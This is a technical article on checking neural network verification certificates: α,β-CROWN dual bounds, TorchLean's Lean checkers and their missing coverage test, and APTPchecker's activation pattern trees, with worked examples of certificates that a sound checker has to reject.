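Gokavarapu (2025), in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*, turns this into a general definition. The paper outlines an experimental protocol, but its contribution here is a set of definitions with short proofs. Let the constraints be Av ≤ b, where v contains all the variables, and let the claim be that gᵀv ≤ γ. A dual bound certificate is a vector λ of non-negative numbers such that

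λᵀA = gᵀ and λᵀb ≤ γ.

Multiplying each constraint by its entry of λ and adding the results gives gᵀv ≤ λᵀb ≤ γ, which proves the claim. In leaf C, the claim m ≥ 0.25 means −x ≤ 0. With the constraints in the order given above, λ = (0, 0, 1, 0) proves it, and the entry 1 is β.

For β = 0.9 the full vector is λ = (0, 0.1, 0.9, 0). The weighted sum is −x ≤ 0.1, so m ≥ 0.15. The 0.1 in λ is the weight on the box constraint −x ≤ 1. In a replay the checker supplies this weight automatically, because taking the minimum over the box assigns the remaining slope to the correct end of the interval. This helps in practice because the condition λᵀA = gᵀ must hold exactly, so a vector that a solver rounds to (0, 0, 0.9, 0) is not a certificate. Gokavarapu avoids this problem by requiring rational numbers and exact arithmetic. A replay avoids it by completing a rounded β to a valid λ.

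The slope α has a similar meaning. The linear program has two lower constraints on the output y of an unstable ReLU, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z. Weighting the first by 1 − α and the second by α gives y ≥ αz. At the root of the example, α = 0.5 weights them equally, and adding half of the upper constraint on the other neuron reproduces the bound −0.25.

Duality also explains why β can raise the bound without limit in some empty leaves but not in others. Wang and colleagues define the inactive side of a split by a strict inequality, z < 0, so no input belongs to leaf C. But β cannot raise the bound there without limit, because the penalty is the same for 2x < 0 and 2x ≤ 0, and x = 0 satisfies the second condition and gives the expression a value of 0.25. If the second neuron's input were instead 2x + 1, and the leaf required x ≥ 0 and 2x + 1 ≤ 0, the conditions would contradict each other by a clear margin.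 With multipliers β₁ and β₂, the expression would be 0.25 + x − β₁x + β₂(2x + 1). Setting β₁ = 1 + 2β₂ reduces it to 0.25 + β₂, which grows without limit as β₂ increases.

Gokavarapu gives empty leaves their own type of evidence, a Farkas certificate, which is a set of non-negative multipliers that make the constraints add up to a contradiction. Here, adding twice −x ≤ 0 to 2x ≤ −1 gives 0 ≤ −1. A checker that replays β needs no separate type, because the ordinary test for a positive bound also accepts an empty leaf.

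### What the checker must test in a leaf

The replay proves a leaf if the following conditions hold:

- Every slope α lies between 0 and 1.
- Every multiplier β is non-negative.
- The penalty is −βz for a neuron split as active and +βz for a neuron split as inactive.
- The intermediate bounds satisfy l ≤ z ≤ u for every input in the leaf, and the certificate or the checker proves this.
- The upper line sz + t of every unstable neuron satisfies sl + t ≥ 0 and su + t ≥ u.

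A neuron may be replaced by z or by zero without relaxation only if the leaf splits it that way or its proven interval lies on one side of zero.

The last condition in the list tests the upper line at two points, although the line must stay above the ReLU on the whole interval. Two points suffice. Any z between l and u can be written as z = (1 − θ)l + θu with θ between 0 and 1. The height of the line at z is the same mixture of its heights at the endpoints:

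sz + t = (1 − θ)(sl + t) + θ(su + t) ≥ θu.

The last step is to show that θu ≥ ReLU(z). The neuron is unstable, so l < 0 < u, and therefore θu ≥ 0. Also, θu − z = −(1 − θ)l ≥ 0, so θu ≥ z. Since ReLU(z) is the larger of 0 and z, θu ≥ ReLU(z).

With this test the checker does not have to compute the slope u/(u − l), and it can accept a line that the verifier has rounded. For l = −1 and u = 2 the exact line is ⅔z + ⅔. Rounding both numbers up to 0.67 gives the heights 0 and 2.01 at the endpoints, so the line passes. Rounding them down to 0.66 gives 1.98 at the right end, below the required 2, and the checker rejects the line. (A checker that itself computes in floating point must round these sums in the safe direction as well.)

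The lower line αz lies at or below the ReLU for every z, so it needs no such test. A wrong interval can therefore invalidate the bound only through an upper line or by making an unstable neuron look stable.

The intermediate bounds in the example are easy to prove because x and 2x are linear in the input, but bounds on deeper neurons are harder to prove. Suppose the network passed w = 0.25 + ReLU(x) − 0.5·ReLU(2x) to another ReLU in a second hidden layer. Interval arithmetic puts ReLU(x) and 0.5·ReLU(2x) between 0 and 1, which gives only −0.75 ≤ w ≤ 1.25. A backward pass with slope 0.5 for the first neuron gives w ≥ −0.25, and a pass on −w with slope 0.5 for the second gives w ≤ 0.75. A checker that uses interval arithmetic cannot confirm either of these tighter bounds if the certificate records only their values, but if it also records the two slopes, the checker can confirm each bound by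 replaying one backward pass.

Optimized intermediate bounds have their own α and β. A certificate that contains such bounds must include these values too. Otherwise, the checker must use wider intervals and may fail to prove some leaves.

Verifiers that solve linear programs can export comparable evidence. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes certificates made up of a proof tree that copies the verifier's search tree and a lemma for each tightened bound. Each lemma contains an established bound, the new bound that follows from it through the ReLU, and a vector that specifies which of the network's equations to combine. In one example the combination is b₂ = −2f₁, where f₁ is the output of a ReLU. Since f₁ is never negative, b₂ cannot be positive, and the neuron with input b₂ must output zero. The verifier derives this at the root, before any splits, so the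 lemma holds in every leaf.

### The complete certificate and its check

*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* classifies α,β-CROWN's evidence as a dual relaxation certificate at each node of a partition search. In the example, the four leaves form the partition and the values of β form the dual part. The complete certificate has these fields:

| Field | Content in the example |
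|---|---|
| Network and margin | hidden weights 1 and 2, output weights 1 and −0.5, constant 0.25 |
| Root box | −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 |
| Intermediate bounds | −1 ≤ z₁ ≤ 1 and −2 ≤ z₂ ≤ 2, computed from the root box |
| Splits | neuron 1 at the root, neuron 2 in both halves |
| α and upper lines | none, because every leaf splits both neurons |
| β in leaves A and B | 0 for both neurons |
| β in leaves C and D | 1 for neuron 1, 0 for neuron 2 |
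| Claimed bound | 0.25 in every leaf |

A larger network would usually have leaves in which some neurons remain unstable. Each such neuron adds either a slope α or the two numbers s and t, depending on the sign of its coefficient.

The checker then proceeds as follows:

1. Read the network, the root box and the property from the original problem files and compare them with the certificate. Otherwise a correct proof about a different network could pass.
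2. Prove the intermediate bounds, layer by layer from the input. A replay for a deeper layer may use only bounds that the checker has already proved.
3. Test coverage: start from the root box, follow every split to both sides, and confirm that each path ends at a leaf in the certificate.
4. For each leaf, test α, β and the upper lines as described above.
5. Run the backward pass once, from the output to the input. Choose each line by the sign of the current coefficient, and take the sign of each penalty from the split.
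6. Minimize the resulting linear expression over the box and require a positive result that is at least as large as the claimed bound.
7. Accept the certificate only if every leaf passes for every margin.

With four leaves, the coverage test only has to check that all four combinations of phases are present. Long lists of boxes or activation patterns need more complex tests. For a property of the form m(x) > 0, the final comparison must be strict. Setting β = 0.75 in leaf C, for example, gives a bound of exactly zero, which the checker should reject. Gokavarapu's rule for closing a leaf accepts zero because the safety margin there is defined so that m ≥ 0 is sufficient.

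Gokavarapu proves that the leaf certificates of a tree together establish the property on the root box, assuming that the splits divide each region into disjoint parts. Disjointness is convenient but not needed for soundness. In the example, the input x = 0 belongs to all four leaves, which is harmless because it only means that the margin there has four proofs.

### Three ways to corrupt it

Changing one output weight from −0.5 to −0.75 gives a network that violates the property:

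m*(x) = 0.25 + ReLU(x) − 0.75·ReLU(2x).

At x = 1 this margin is 0.25 + 1 − 1.5 = −0.25, so a sound checker must reject every certificate for m*. Three small errors show which of its tests lead to the rejection.

The first error is a missing leaf. For m*, leaf B still has the bound 0.25, leaf C has it with β = 1, and leaf D has it with β = 1.5, because the expression there is 0.25 − 1.5x + βx. All three proofs are correct. Only leaf A fails, where the expression is 0.25 − 0.5x and the penalty for x ≥ 0 can only make the slope steeper. A faulty verifier could lose leaf A and export the other three. Every test on the individual leaves would pass, and only the coverage test would find that both neurons can be active at once. (If the certificate for the original m lacked leaf C, the property would still be proved, since x = 0 also lies in leaf A. The coverage test would reject that certificate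 too, which is an error on the safe side.)

A negative β can wrongly close the failing leaf. With β = −0.5, the penalty in leaf A becomes +0.5x, which cancels the −0.5x and gives a bound of 0.25, even though the leaf contains the counterexample x = 1. The replay's arithmetic is correct, but βz is now negative, and the proof is valid only if it is non-negative. Testing that β ≥ 0 catches this error. A wrong split sign has the same effect but passes the test, as with β = +0.5 and a penalty of +βx. The checker should therefore derive the sign from the neuron's phase and never read it from the file.

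The third error needs no splits at all. Suppose that the certificate treats the root box as a single leaf and records −2 ≤ z₂ ≤ 0.2 for the second neuron, where the correct upper bound is 2. It uses the upper line 0.1·z₂ + 0.2, which has the height 0 at −2 and 0.22 at 0.2, so the line passes both endpoint tests against the recorded interval. With α = 0.15 the backward pass gives

0.25 + 0.15x − 0.75(0.2x + 0.2) = 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.1.

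The certificate covers the whole box, α is in range, no β appears, and the bound is positive. The checker finds the error only when it checks the proof of the intermediate bounds, where it rejects the recorded upper bound of 0.2 because 2x reaches 2 on the box. If the certificate had given the correct interval with the same line, it would have failed the test at the right end, where the line's value is 0.1·2 + 0.2 = 0.4 but must be at least 2.

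### An input split at zero

The verifier needs only two leaves, not four, if it cuts the input interval at its midpoint into the boxes [−1, 0] and [0, 1]. On the left box, both 2x and x are at most zero, so both neurons are inactive and the margin is 0.25. On the right box, both neurons are active and the margin is 0.25 + x − x, which is again 0.25. Neither leaf needs values of α or β. The coverage test only has to check that the two intervals meet at zero and together span −1 to 1.

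The reduction comes from the intermediate bounds. After the input split, the verifier computes new intervals for both neurons, and both are stable in the new box. After the split on the first neuron, it kept −2 ≤ z₂ ≤ 2, which does not reflect that x ≥ 0 also makes the second neuron stable. Recomputing the intervals by Wang and colleagues' formula would not have helped, because the formula bounds a neuron's input using only splits in earlier layers, and the two neurons are in the same layer. A certificate could still prove 2x ≥ 0 from x ≥ 0 with a multiplier of 2, and the neuron split would then also need only two leaves. The checker would then have to prove these tighter bounds separately in each half.

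The cut happens to fall exactly where both ReLUs bend, but an input split can succeed without this coincidence. If the root box is [−1, 2], the verifier cuts it at the midpoint, 0.5. The right half is proved immediately because both neurons are active there. The left half, [−1, 0.5], has a best bound of about −0.08, so the verifier cuts it again at −0.25. On [−1, −0.25] both neurons are inactive. On [−0.25, 0.5] both remain unstable, but the smaller box allows a tighter upper line. With α = 0.67 and the line 0.67·z₂ + 0.34, which passes both endpoint tests for −0.5 ≤ z₂ ≤ 1, the terms in x cancel and the bound is 0.25 − 0.17 = 0.08. Together, the three leaves prove the property. The checker can use the same backward pass for them as for the neuron splits, but without penalties and with a separate table of intermediate bounds for each box.

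## TorchLean's check of exported α,β-CROWN leaf boxes

With some added code, an α,β-CROWN run can export the input boxes it closed, which form part of such a certificate. The TorchLean library reads the exported file in Lean.

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant. A small program called the kernel checks each proof, so nobody has to trust the person or program that wrote it. TorchLean lets users define a neural network in Lean, run or train it, and prove theorems about the same definition. Its developers work at the California Institute of Technology, Washington University in St. Louis and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, where most of α,β-CROWN's developers also work. The paper *TorchLean* treats external verifiers as optional producers of certificates, which Lean must check against its own definition of the network.

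TorchLean has two file formats for α,β-CROWN's results. The leaf file lists many boxes with their bounds but contains no data for recomputing a bound. The per-node certificate contains that data, but only for one box and without a search tree.

### The leaf file

TorchLean's *Verification Certificates* documents the leaf file, `abcrown_leaf_cert_v0_1.json`. JSON is a text format for structured data. The file has four top-level fields, and each entry in `leaves` has six fields of its own:

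| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| `format` | name and version of the format |
| `input_dim` | number of inputs, 2 in the documented example |
| `root` | lower and upper limits of the root box, in the example −4.8 to 4.8 for one input and −10.8 to 10.8 for the other |
| `leaves` | list of the closed leaves |
| `lo`, `hi` (per leaf) | lower and upper limits of the leaf box |
| `lb` (per leaf) | lower bounds that α,β-CROWN had when it closed the leaf |
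| `threshold` (per leaf) | the number that each entry of `lb` should exceed |
| `witness_idx` (per leaf) | position of an entry of `lb` that exceeds its threshold |
| `witness_margin` (per leaf) | the difference between `lb` and `threshold` at that position |

For a single margin m(x), `lb` can have one entry and `threshold` can be zero, so that the leaf passes if its lower bound on m is positive. If `lb` has several entries, at least one has to exceed its threshold. This suits a property of the form "at least one of these conditions holds", and `witness_idx` then records which condition the verifier proved, which the published algorithm discards. A ten-class classifier, however, needs nine positive margins. If one `lb` array held the lower bounds for all nine, a leaf could pass with eight of them negative, so each margin would need its own file.

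None of the documented fields identifies the network or the property. A user has to know from elsewhere which run produced the file.

To create the file, the user sets the variable `ABCROWN_CERT_OUT` to a path before starting α,β-CROWN. The documented way to produce the file uses a separate repository, not included in TorchLean, that trains neural controllers and verifies them with α,β-CROWN. Users have to add the export code to that repository's verification script themselves. After the run ends, the script writes the file with the bounds each leaf had when the verifier closed that leaf.

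The threshold rule copies the filter that α,β-CROWN's input-splitting code uses to remove proved boxes, so the format fits runs that split only inputs. A leaf from a neuron split is generally not a box, and the file has no field for a neuron's phase.

### What Lean tests

The command `lake exe verify -- abcrown-leaf <path>` checks the file at that path. Without a path, it checks a bundled sample file, so the verdict does not apply to the user's own run.

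TorchLean's *AbCrown Leaf Certificate* describes two tests for each leaf. The leaf box must be contained in the root box, and at least one entry of `lb` must be strictly greater than its threshold. Code in TorchLean's tutorial shows that the witness test fails if `witness_idx` is out of range, and callers usually then try the other entries. Lean also checks that the dimensions and array lengths agree.

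The threshold test is strict, so a lower bound of exactly zero does not prove m(x) > 0 in this format. Comparing two floating-point numbers involves no rounding, so the tests are exact for the numbers as Lean reads them. The tests can detect a truncated file, arrays of the wrong length or a leaf that the exporter recorded before the verifier had proved it. The API page recommends using the checker to test export and import code and to review certificates.

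According to the documentation, Lean does not prove the bounds, so the user must trust α,β-CROWN for every number in `lb`. The previous section's altered network, m*(x) = 0.25 + ReLU(x) − 0.75·ReLU(2x), has a margin of −0.25 at x = 1. A leaf file for it could contain one leaf from −1 to 1 with `threshold` = 0 and `lb` = 0.1, the false bound that came from a wrong intermediate interval. Lean would accept this file. It could not detect the wrong interval, because the file contains no intermediate bounds and no α or β values.

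TorchLean's *Two-Stage Verification Workflows* repeats that the leaf files do not yet contain a checkable proof of the bounds. It advises users to record the exact version of the external code and its Python environment so they can later compare Lean's result with the original run.

### A missing box

The documented tests examine each leaf separately. None of them establishes that the leaves together fill the root box.

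The nesting test cannot fail on an unmodified file from the documented exporter, because the exporter computes the root box from the leaves instead of copying it from the property. For each input, it takes the smallest `lo` and the largest `hi`, so every leaf lies inside the root box. The documentation explains that the exporter does this because the first subproblem a run processes may not be the full root box. The test can still find errors in edited files or files from another exporter.

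Consider a property with two inputs, x and y, both between 0 and 4, and the margin

m(x, y) = max(|x − 1.5|, |y − 1.5|) − 0.4.

A ReLU network can compute this exactly, since |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t) and max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a). At the point (1.5, 1.5) the margin is −0.4, so the property is false. Suppose the verifier cuts both inputs at 2, which gives four squares with sides of length 2, and then cuts the lower left square into four unit squares. Because of a programming error it loses one of the seven leaves, the square where both inputs lie between 1 and 2. It exports the other six:

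| Leaf | x | y | Area | Minimum of m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 4 | 0 to 2 | 4 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0 to 2 | 2 to 4 | 4 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 | 4 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 1 | 0.1 |

The missing square is in the interior of the root box. The smallest and largest limits among the six leaves are therefore still 0 and 4, so the exporter writes the correct root. If the verifier reports a lower bound of 0.05 for each leaf, all six bounds are sound and exceed the threshold of zero. The file then passes every documented test, and recomputing the six bounds would not reveal an error.

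As documented, the check would accept even a file with an empty list of leaves, because a condition on every leaf holds when there are no leaves. The program that reads the file may reject an empty list for another reason.

This description applies to version 0.1 of the format, as TorchLean documented it in May 2026. Reservoir (2026), a registry of Lean packages, lists five releases of TorchLean, the latest from August 4. In July, TorchLean's README, *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean*, advertised "α/β-CROWN-style artifact replay", and a later edition describes a reorganized repository. Neither edition mentions a coverage test, but neither describes the leaf checker in detail, so the newer code may contain an undocumented test.

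### Replaying the cuts

The simplest way to test coverage is for the exporter to record, for each split, which input the verifier cut and at what value. The checker would start from the root box in the original property and apply the cuts in order. Cutting input xᵢ at the value c makes c the upper limit of xᵢ in one half and the lower limit in the other. Every point in the parent box satisfies xᵢ ≤ c or xᵢ ≥ c, so it lies in at least one half. Repeating this argument at every cut proves that the leaf boxes together cover the root box.

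The checker then confirms that each of these boxes lies inside a leaf box with a proved bound. The leaf box may be larger than the box from the tree, because a bound that holds on a box also holds on every part of it.

A tree with n leaves has n − 1 cuts, so the work grows linearly with the number of leaves. In the example, six cuts produce seven boxes. The path with x ≤ 2, y ≤ 2, x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 1 ends at a box that has no leaf in the file, so the checker rejects the certificate.

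The current file has no field for the cuts, but a checker could recover suitable ones from the boxes. It would look for a value at which it can cut the root without cutting through a leaf, divide the leaves between the two halves, and repeat the search in each half. If the leaves come from repeated input splits, such a value always exists, because the verifier's first cut is one. In the example, the search would end at the square that contains no leaf.

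### Adding up the volumes

A checker can also test a list of leaf boxes without building a tree. The leaves cover the root box if they all lie inside it, no two overlap except at their boundaries, and their volumes add up to the root's volume.

To see why, suppose all three conditions hold but some input p lies in no leaf. There are finitely many leaves, and each includes its edges, so p lies at a positive distance from all of them. The leaves would then also miss a small region of the root box around p, so their total volume would be less than the root's, which contradicts the third condition. In the example, the leaf areas add up to 15, but the root's area is 16.

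The overlap test is necessary because a duplicate can hide a gap. If the file listed leaf 4 twice, the areas would add up to 16. Two boxes do not overlap if, for at least one input, the upper limit of one is at most the lower limit of the other. Testing every pair is slow for large files, since 200,000 leaves form about 20 billion pairs, while replaying the tree for those leaves takes 199,999 cuts.

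The checker must also confirm that every lower limit is below its upper limit, because two reversed intervals have negative widths whose product is positive. If the property fixes an input at a single value, every box has zero volume, so the checker must leave that input out of the product. A run that clips parts off its boxes fails the volume test even if it is sound, because the clipped parts need a separate proof.

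The checker must compute the volumes exactly, because rounding can hide a missing leaf. If the root has volume 1, a leaf produced by 60 halvings has volume 2⁻⁶⁰. Without that leaf, the correct total is 1 − 2⁻⁶⁰, which 64-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds to 1. Every finite floating-point number is an integer times a power of two, so a checker can avoid rounding by using integers of arbitrary length.

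### Shared endpoints and decimal numbers

Two leaves meet only if they store the same number for their common edge, because infinitely many real inputs lie between any two neighboring floating-point numbers. If an exporter computes each box separately from its center and width, rounding can make the two copies differ. For example, one box might end at the 32-bit number just below 0.1 and the other start at the next 32-bit number, leaving a gap of about 7 × 10⁻⁹. An exact volume test would detect this gap, but a test with a tolerance of one in a million would probably miss it.

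JSON stores numbers as decimals. Nine significant digits are enough to recover any 32-bit floating-point number, and 17 any 64-bit number. If the exporter prints fewer, the printed boxes are no longer the ones the verifier bounded. Suppose the verifier cut at 0.12345678 and the file contains 0.1235. The left leaf now extends about 0.00004 past the original cut, and its bound need not hold on the extra strip. A coverage test cannot find this error, because both copies of the shared edge change in the same way and the leaves still meet. A checker can avoid the problem by recomputing the bound on the printed box, and a verifier can avoid it by printing exact fractions.

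The root box in the file must also contain the root box in the original property. Suppose the unit square in the example is present but leaves 1 and 3 are missing. The exporter then computes a root box with x between 0 and 2 and y between 0 and 4. The remaining leaves fill this box exactly, with a total area of 8, so a coverage test that used the file's own root would pass even though half of the original inputs had no proof.

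Decimal bounds also complicate this comparison. The root box in the documented example ends at 4.8, which has no exact binary form. The nearest 32-bit floating-point number is about 4.8000002, but the nearest 64-bit one is slightly below 4.8, so a leaf that ends there misses a tiny part of the root box. A checker can read 4.8 as exactly 24/5 and require the leaves to reach it, but the verifier would then have to round its root box outward before starting.

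### The per-node certificate

TorchLean's second format gives Lean enough data to recompute bounds. TorchLean's *CROWNNodeCertAlphaBeta* describes a JSON file with entries for the nodes of the network's computation graph, where a node is one operation, such as an affine layer or a layer of ReLUs. The entries can contain:

- intervals for the node's values (`ibp`);
- linear lower and upper bounds on these values in terms of the network input x (`crown`);
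- the slopes of the lower lines for unstable neurons (`alpha`);
- a phase for each neuron (`beta`), with 1 for active, −1 for inactive and 0 for unsplit.

Lean takes the weights from its own copy of the network. It takes the slopes from the file and does not optimize them. Going through the nodes from input to output, it applies its rule for each operation to the bounds of the preceding nodes and compares the result with the bounds in the file. This forward pass expresses each node's bounds in terms of x before moving to the next node. α,β-CROWN's backward pass may give different linear expressions, so a producer has to prepare the certificate for Lean's rule.

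The `beta` entries give each ReLU neuron's phase, not the multipliers that α,β-CROWN optimizes. Lean accepts an active phase only if the lower bound on the neuron's input is at least zero, and an inactive phase only if the upper bound is at most zero. TorchLean illustrates this with a ReLU whose input is x − 0.5, for x between 0 and 1. On the whole box, the input ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, so only phase 0 (neither active nor inactive) is valid. If the verifier splits the box at x = 0.5, the neuron is inactive in the left half and active in the right half, and Lean uses the exact ReLU rule in both.

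A neuron split fails this test if the intervals are unchanged from the root. In leaf C of the hand-checked certificate, the first neuron was active although its recorded interval was still −1 to 1, and the proof needed the multiplier β = 1. Lean would reject the active phase, and the format has no field for the multiplier. The per-node certificate can therefore support a leaf from an input split, but not one that the verifier closed with β. For the leaves it does support, the phases are redundant because the intervals already show which neurons are stable.

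The per-node check uses the intervals in the file without verifying them. TorchLean's separate interval checker recomputes each interval from the preceding ones, but it can confirm only intervals that come from interval arithmetic.

### Tolerance and theorem

According to TorchLean's *Common Certificate Helpers*, the per-node checker tests whether the coefficients and constants are equal up to an absolute tolerance, because JSON stores decimals. The paper instead describes a one-sided comparison, which accepts any weaker bound.

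This rule can reject a sound certificate, because a lower bound in the file that is well below the computed one is safe but fails the comparison. It can also accept a slightly unsound certificate, because a lower bound that is too high by less than the tolerance passes.

The error can also grow from node to node, because Lean starts each step from the bounds in the file. Suppose the tolerance is 10⁻⁶ and five operations in a row each multiply their input by 10. If each stated lower bound is higher than the one Lean computes by the full tolerance, the error after the fifth operation is 11,111 × 10⁻⁶, or about 0.011. A margin of 0.005 would then not prove the property. The checker could avoid this by starting each step from its own results and using the stated bounds only for comparison.

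The theorem behind the per-node check is `crown_checker_encloses_semantics`, which TorchLean's *End-to-end CROWN certificate-checking framework (graph dialect)* states for real numbers. The theorem assumes that each node comes after the nodes it depends on, that every bound in the certificate equals the output of the step rule, and that this rule is sound for every operation in the network. Under these assumptions, each node's true value lies between its certified bounds. The proof goes through the nodes in order and uses the rule's soundness to show that each node's bounds are correct if the earlier nodes' bounds are.

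The theorem does not fix the step rule, so it can apply to different kinds of certificates. Another theorem, `alphaBetaCrown_transfer_sound`, covers the rule with slopes and phases. TorchLean's *CROWN/LiRPA soundness proofs (overview)* places the proofs for individual operations in a separate file.

These theorems do not apply directly to an accepted file, because they require exact equality in real arithmetic, while the command computes in floating point and allows a tolerance. TorchLean's *Proof-level IBP certificate soundness for the graph dialect* describes the same difference for the interval checker, whose theorem also requires exact equality at every node. Connecting the floating-point computation to the theorem for linear bounds requires a separate theorem about rounding, as the page on the CROWN framework states. Such a theorem could use the tools described in the later README for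 proving rounding bounds on individual operations.

The documentation of the α/β format reports no tests on networks of realistic size, and its examples use a single ReLU. A demonstration of plain interval bounds uses a network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output. The theorem for intervals covers affine layers, ReLUs and several other operations, but not convolution, which most image classifiers use.

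File size could also become a problem. For a layer of 256 neurons and an image of 784 pixels, the two linear bounds contain about 402,000 numbers, and a certificate for every leaf would store that many for each box. Since Lean recomputes these numbers, the format could leave them out and keep only the slopes and any intervals that Lean cannot derive.

### Three levels of confidence

The documentation distinguishes three levels of confidence. Structural checking shows that a file is internally consistent. Recompute-and-compare checking also shows that Lean can reproduce the arithmetic. Full soundness also requires Lean to check the computation that produced the bounds.

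TorchLean checks the leaf file only at the structural level. It checks the per-node certificate at the recompute-and-compare level for one box, and the soundness theorems could raise that check to full soundness if someone proved the missing result about rounding. TorchLean's documentation outlines a possible extension of the leaf check in which Lean would recompute the bound for each leaf box, compare it with `lb` and then apply the threshold test. Lean would need the network and either the slopes for each leaf or a fixed way of choosing them.

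None of these levels includes coverage. Even with a complete Lean proof for all six leaves, the property in the example with the missing square would still be false.

The `verify` command is a compiled program that prints a verdict, but it does not produce a Lean proof. According to the later README, an accepted certificate guarantees something about the network only together with the checker's soundness theorem and its assumptions, and a Lean proof requires the kernel to check the evidence of acceptance. A user who relies on the printed verdict must also trust Lean's compiler and the software that runs the program.

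## Activation pattern trees and the APTPchecker

A TorchLean leaf file lists a bound for every leaf but lacks the information Lean would need to recompute it, and it can describe only boxes. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2025) proposes a file that records only which neurons the verifier split to reach each leaf and whether it fixed each one as active or inactive. The file contains no bounds. A separate program, APTPchecker, proves every leaf again from the network's weights.

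Such a list of neurons and phases is an activation pattern, and APTP stands for "activation pattern tree proofs". The three researchers, who also develop NeuralSAT, modified both NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN to write these files. Their paper appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. Duong's publication list from February 2026 contains no later paper on proof checking.

### A proof with four leaves

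Branch-and-bound normally discards a subproblem's split history when the subproblem closes. Duong and colleagues have the verifier first copy this history into the proof as an activation pattern. This adds little overhead because the history is already in memory.

Their example is a network with two inputs, x₁ between −2 and 2 and x₂ between −1 and 1, and four hidden neurons, v₁ to v₄. The property is that the output y₁ is always greater than the output y₂. The verifier cannot prove this on the whole root box, so it splits v₄. The inactive half closes at once. In the active half the verifier splits v₂, and again the inactive side closes. It then splits v₁ on the remaining side, and both halves close. The leaves have the numbers of their nodes in the tree:

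| Leaf | Recorded pattern | Complete patterns it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | v₄ inactive | 8 |
| 5 | v₄ active, v₂ inactive | 4 |
| 6 | v₄ active, v₂ active, v₁ active | 2 |
| 7 | v₄ active, v₂ active, v₁ inactive | 2 |

Four neurons have 2⁴ = 16 complete patterns, and each leaf covers every pattern that matches its recorded phases. The verifier did not need to split v₃.

The file is readable text in a syntax similar to VNN-LIB. It declares the inputs, outputs and hidden neurons, states the root box and the negated property y₁ ≤ y₂, and lists the leaves, joined by "or". Leaf 5, for example, is `(and (< N_2 0) (>= N_4 0))`. The file omits the network's weights because the checker can read them from the original network file. A leaf reached through ten splits takes ten short entries, while TorchLean's per-node certificate can need hundreds of thousands of numbers for one layer in one box.

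The checking algorithm takes the network and the property as separate inputs, so it does not have to rely on the copy of the root box in the proof file.

### Coverage of activation patterns

At any input, each hidden neuron receives a number that is either negative or not, so the input follows exactly one branch at every split and ends in exactly one leaf. The leaves therefore cover the root box if every split in the tree has both of its branches. This test is simpler than the one for boxes because every split is at zero, which leaves no decimal endpoints that could fail to meet.

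However, the file contains a list of leaves, not the tree. APTPchecker starts with a test named RepOK, which raises an error unless the list forms a proper tree. Duong and colleagues do not spell out how this test works, but a checker can rebuild a tree as follows:

1. Find a neuron that occurs in every pattern on the list. The root of the tree must be such a neuron, since every path starts there.
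2. Divide the list into the patterns where this neuron is active and those where it is inactive, and delete the neuron from all of them.
3. Repeat this in each half until only a single empty pattern remains, which is a leaf.

The checker rejects the list if a half contains no patterns, or if several patterns remain and no neuron occurs in all of them.

In the example, v₄ occurs in all four patterns. Dividing on v₄ puts only leaf 3 in the inactive half, and its pattern is now empty. In the active half, v₂ occurs in all three patterns and separates leaf 5 from leaves 6 and 7, which v₁ then separates. If the verifier had lost leaf 7, the inactive side of v₁ would be empty, and the checker would reject the file.

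When several neurons occur in every pattern, the checker can split on any of them. Replacing each node that splits the chosen neuron with that node's active branch turns the original tree into one whose leaves are exactly the patterns in the active half. The same works for the inactive half, using the inactive branches, so the checker never has to go back and try another neuron.

A list can cover every input without coming from a tree. Take three neurons a, b and c, and these five patterns:

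- a active, b inactive;
- b active, c inactive;
- c active, a inactive;
- all three active;
- all three inactive.

The first three patterns cover two complete patterns each and the last two cover one each. They do not overlap, so together they cover all eight. But no neuron occurs in all five, so the procedure above rejects the list. A verifier could produce such a list if it reused what it learned in one branch to skip work in another. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) describes a search of this kind in NeuralSAT, which analyzes each conflict between phases and learns a rule that excludes it.

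If no two patterns overlap, a checker can count instead. A pattern with k phases covers a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of all complete patterns, so the list covers them all if and only if the fractions add up to 1. Here the sum is 3 · ¼ + 2 · ⅛ = 1. As with the volumes of boxes, the checker has to compute the sum exactly.

Counting fails if patterns may overlap. The checker then has to decide whether a logical formula, the patterns joined by "or", is true for every assignment of phases. This is the tautology problem, and no known method solves it quickly in all cases. In practice, a logical satisfiability (SAT) solver could search for an assignment outside all the patterns and, if it found none, export a proof in a standard format such as DRAT, for which checkers already exist. The checker needs neither the solver nor the proof if the patterns form a binary tree.

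### Solving each leaf again

After the tree test, APTPchecker turns each leaf into a set of constraints that describe the network, the root box, the leaf's phases and the negated property. It then uses Gurobi to check whether any input satisfies them all. If none does, the constraints are infeasible and the leaf contains no counterexample. The checker returns "certified" if every leaf is infeasible and "uncertified" as soon as one is not.

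The constraints form a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), in which every constraint is linear but some variables may take only whole values. A ReLU with input z and output y gets a phase variable p, which is 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ p·u, y ≤ z − l(1 − p).

When p = 1, the last inequality becomes y ≤ z. Together with y ≥ z and y ≥ 0, this forces y = z and z ≥ 0, as for an active neuron. When p = 0, the third inequality becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0 and z ≤ 0. Unlike the lines in bound propagation, this encoding is exact as long as l ≤ z ≤ u.

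In leaf 3 of the example, v₄ is inactive, which adds the constraint 0.6v₁ + 0.9v₂ − 0.1 ≤ 0 on the outputs of the earlier neurons v₁ and v₂. The solver uses this non-strict inequality in place of the strict one in the file, which is safe because it can only make the leaf larger. Gurobi finds no solution that also satisfies y₁ ≤ y₂.

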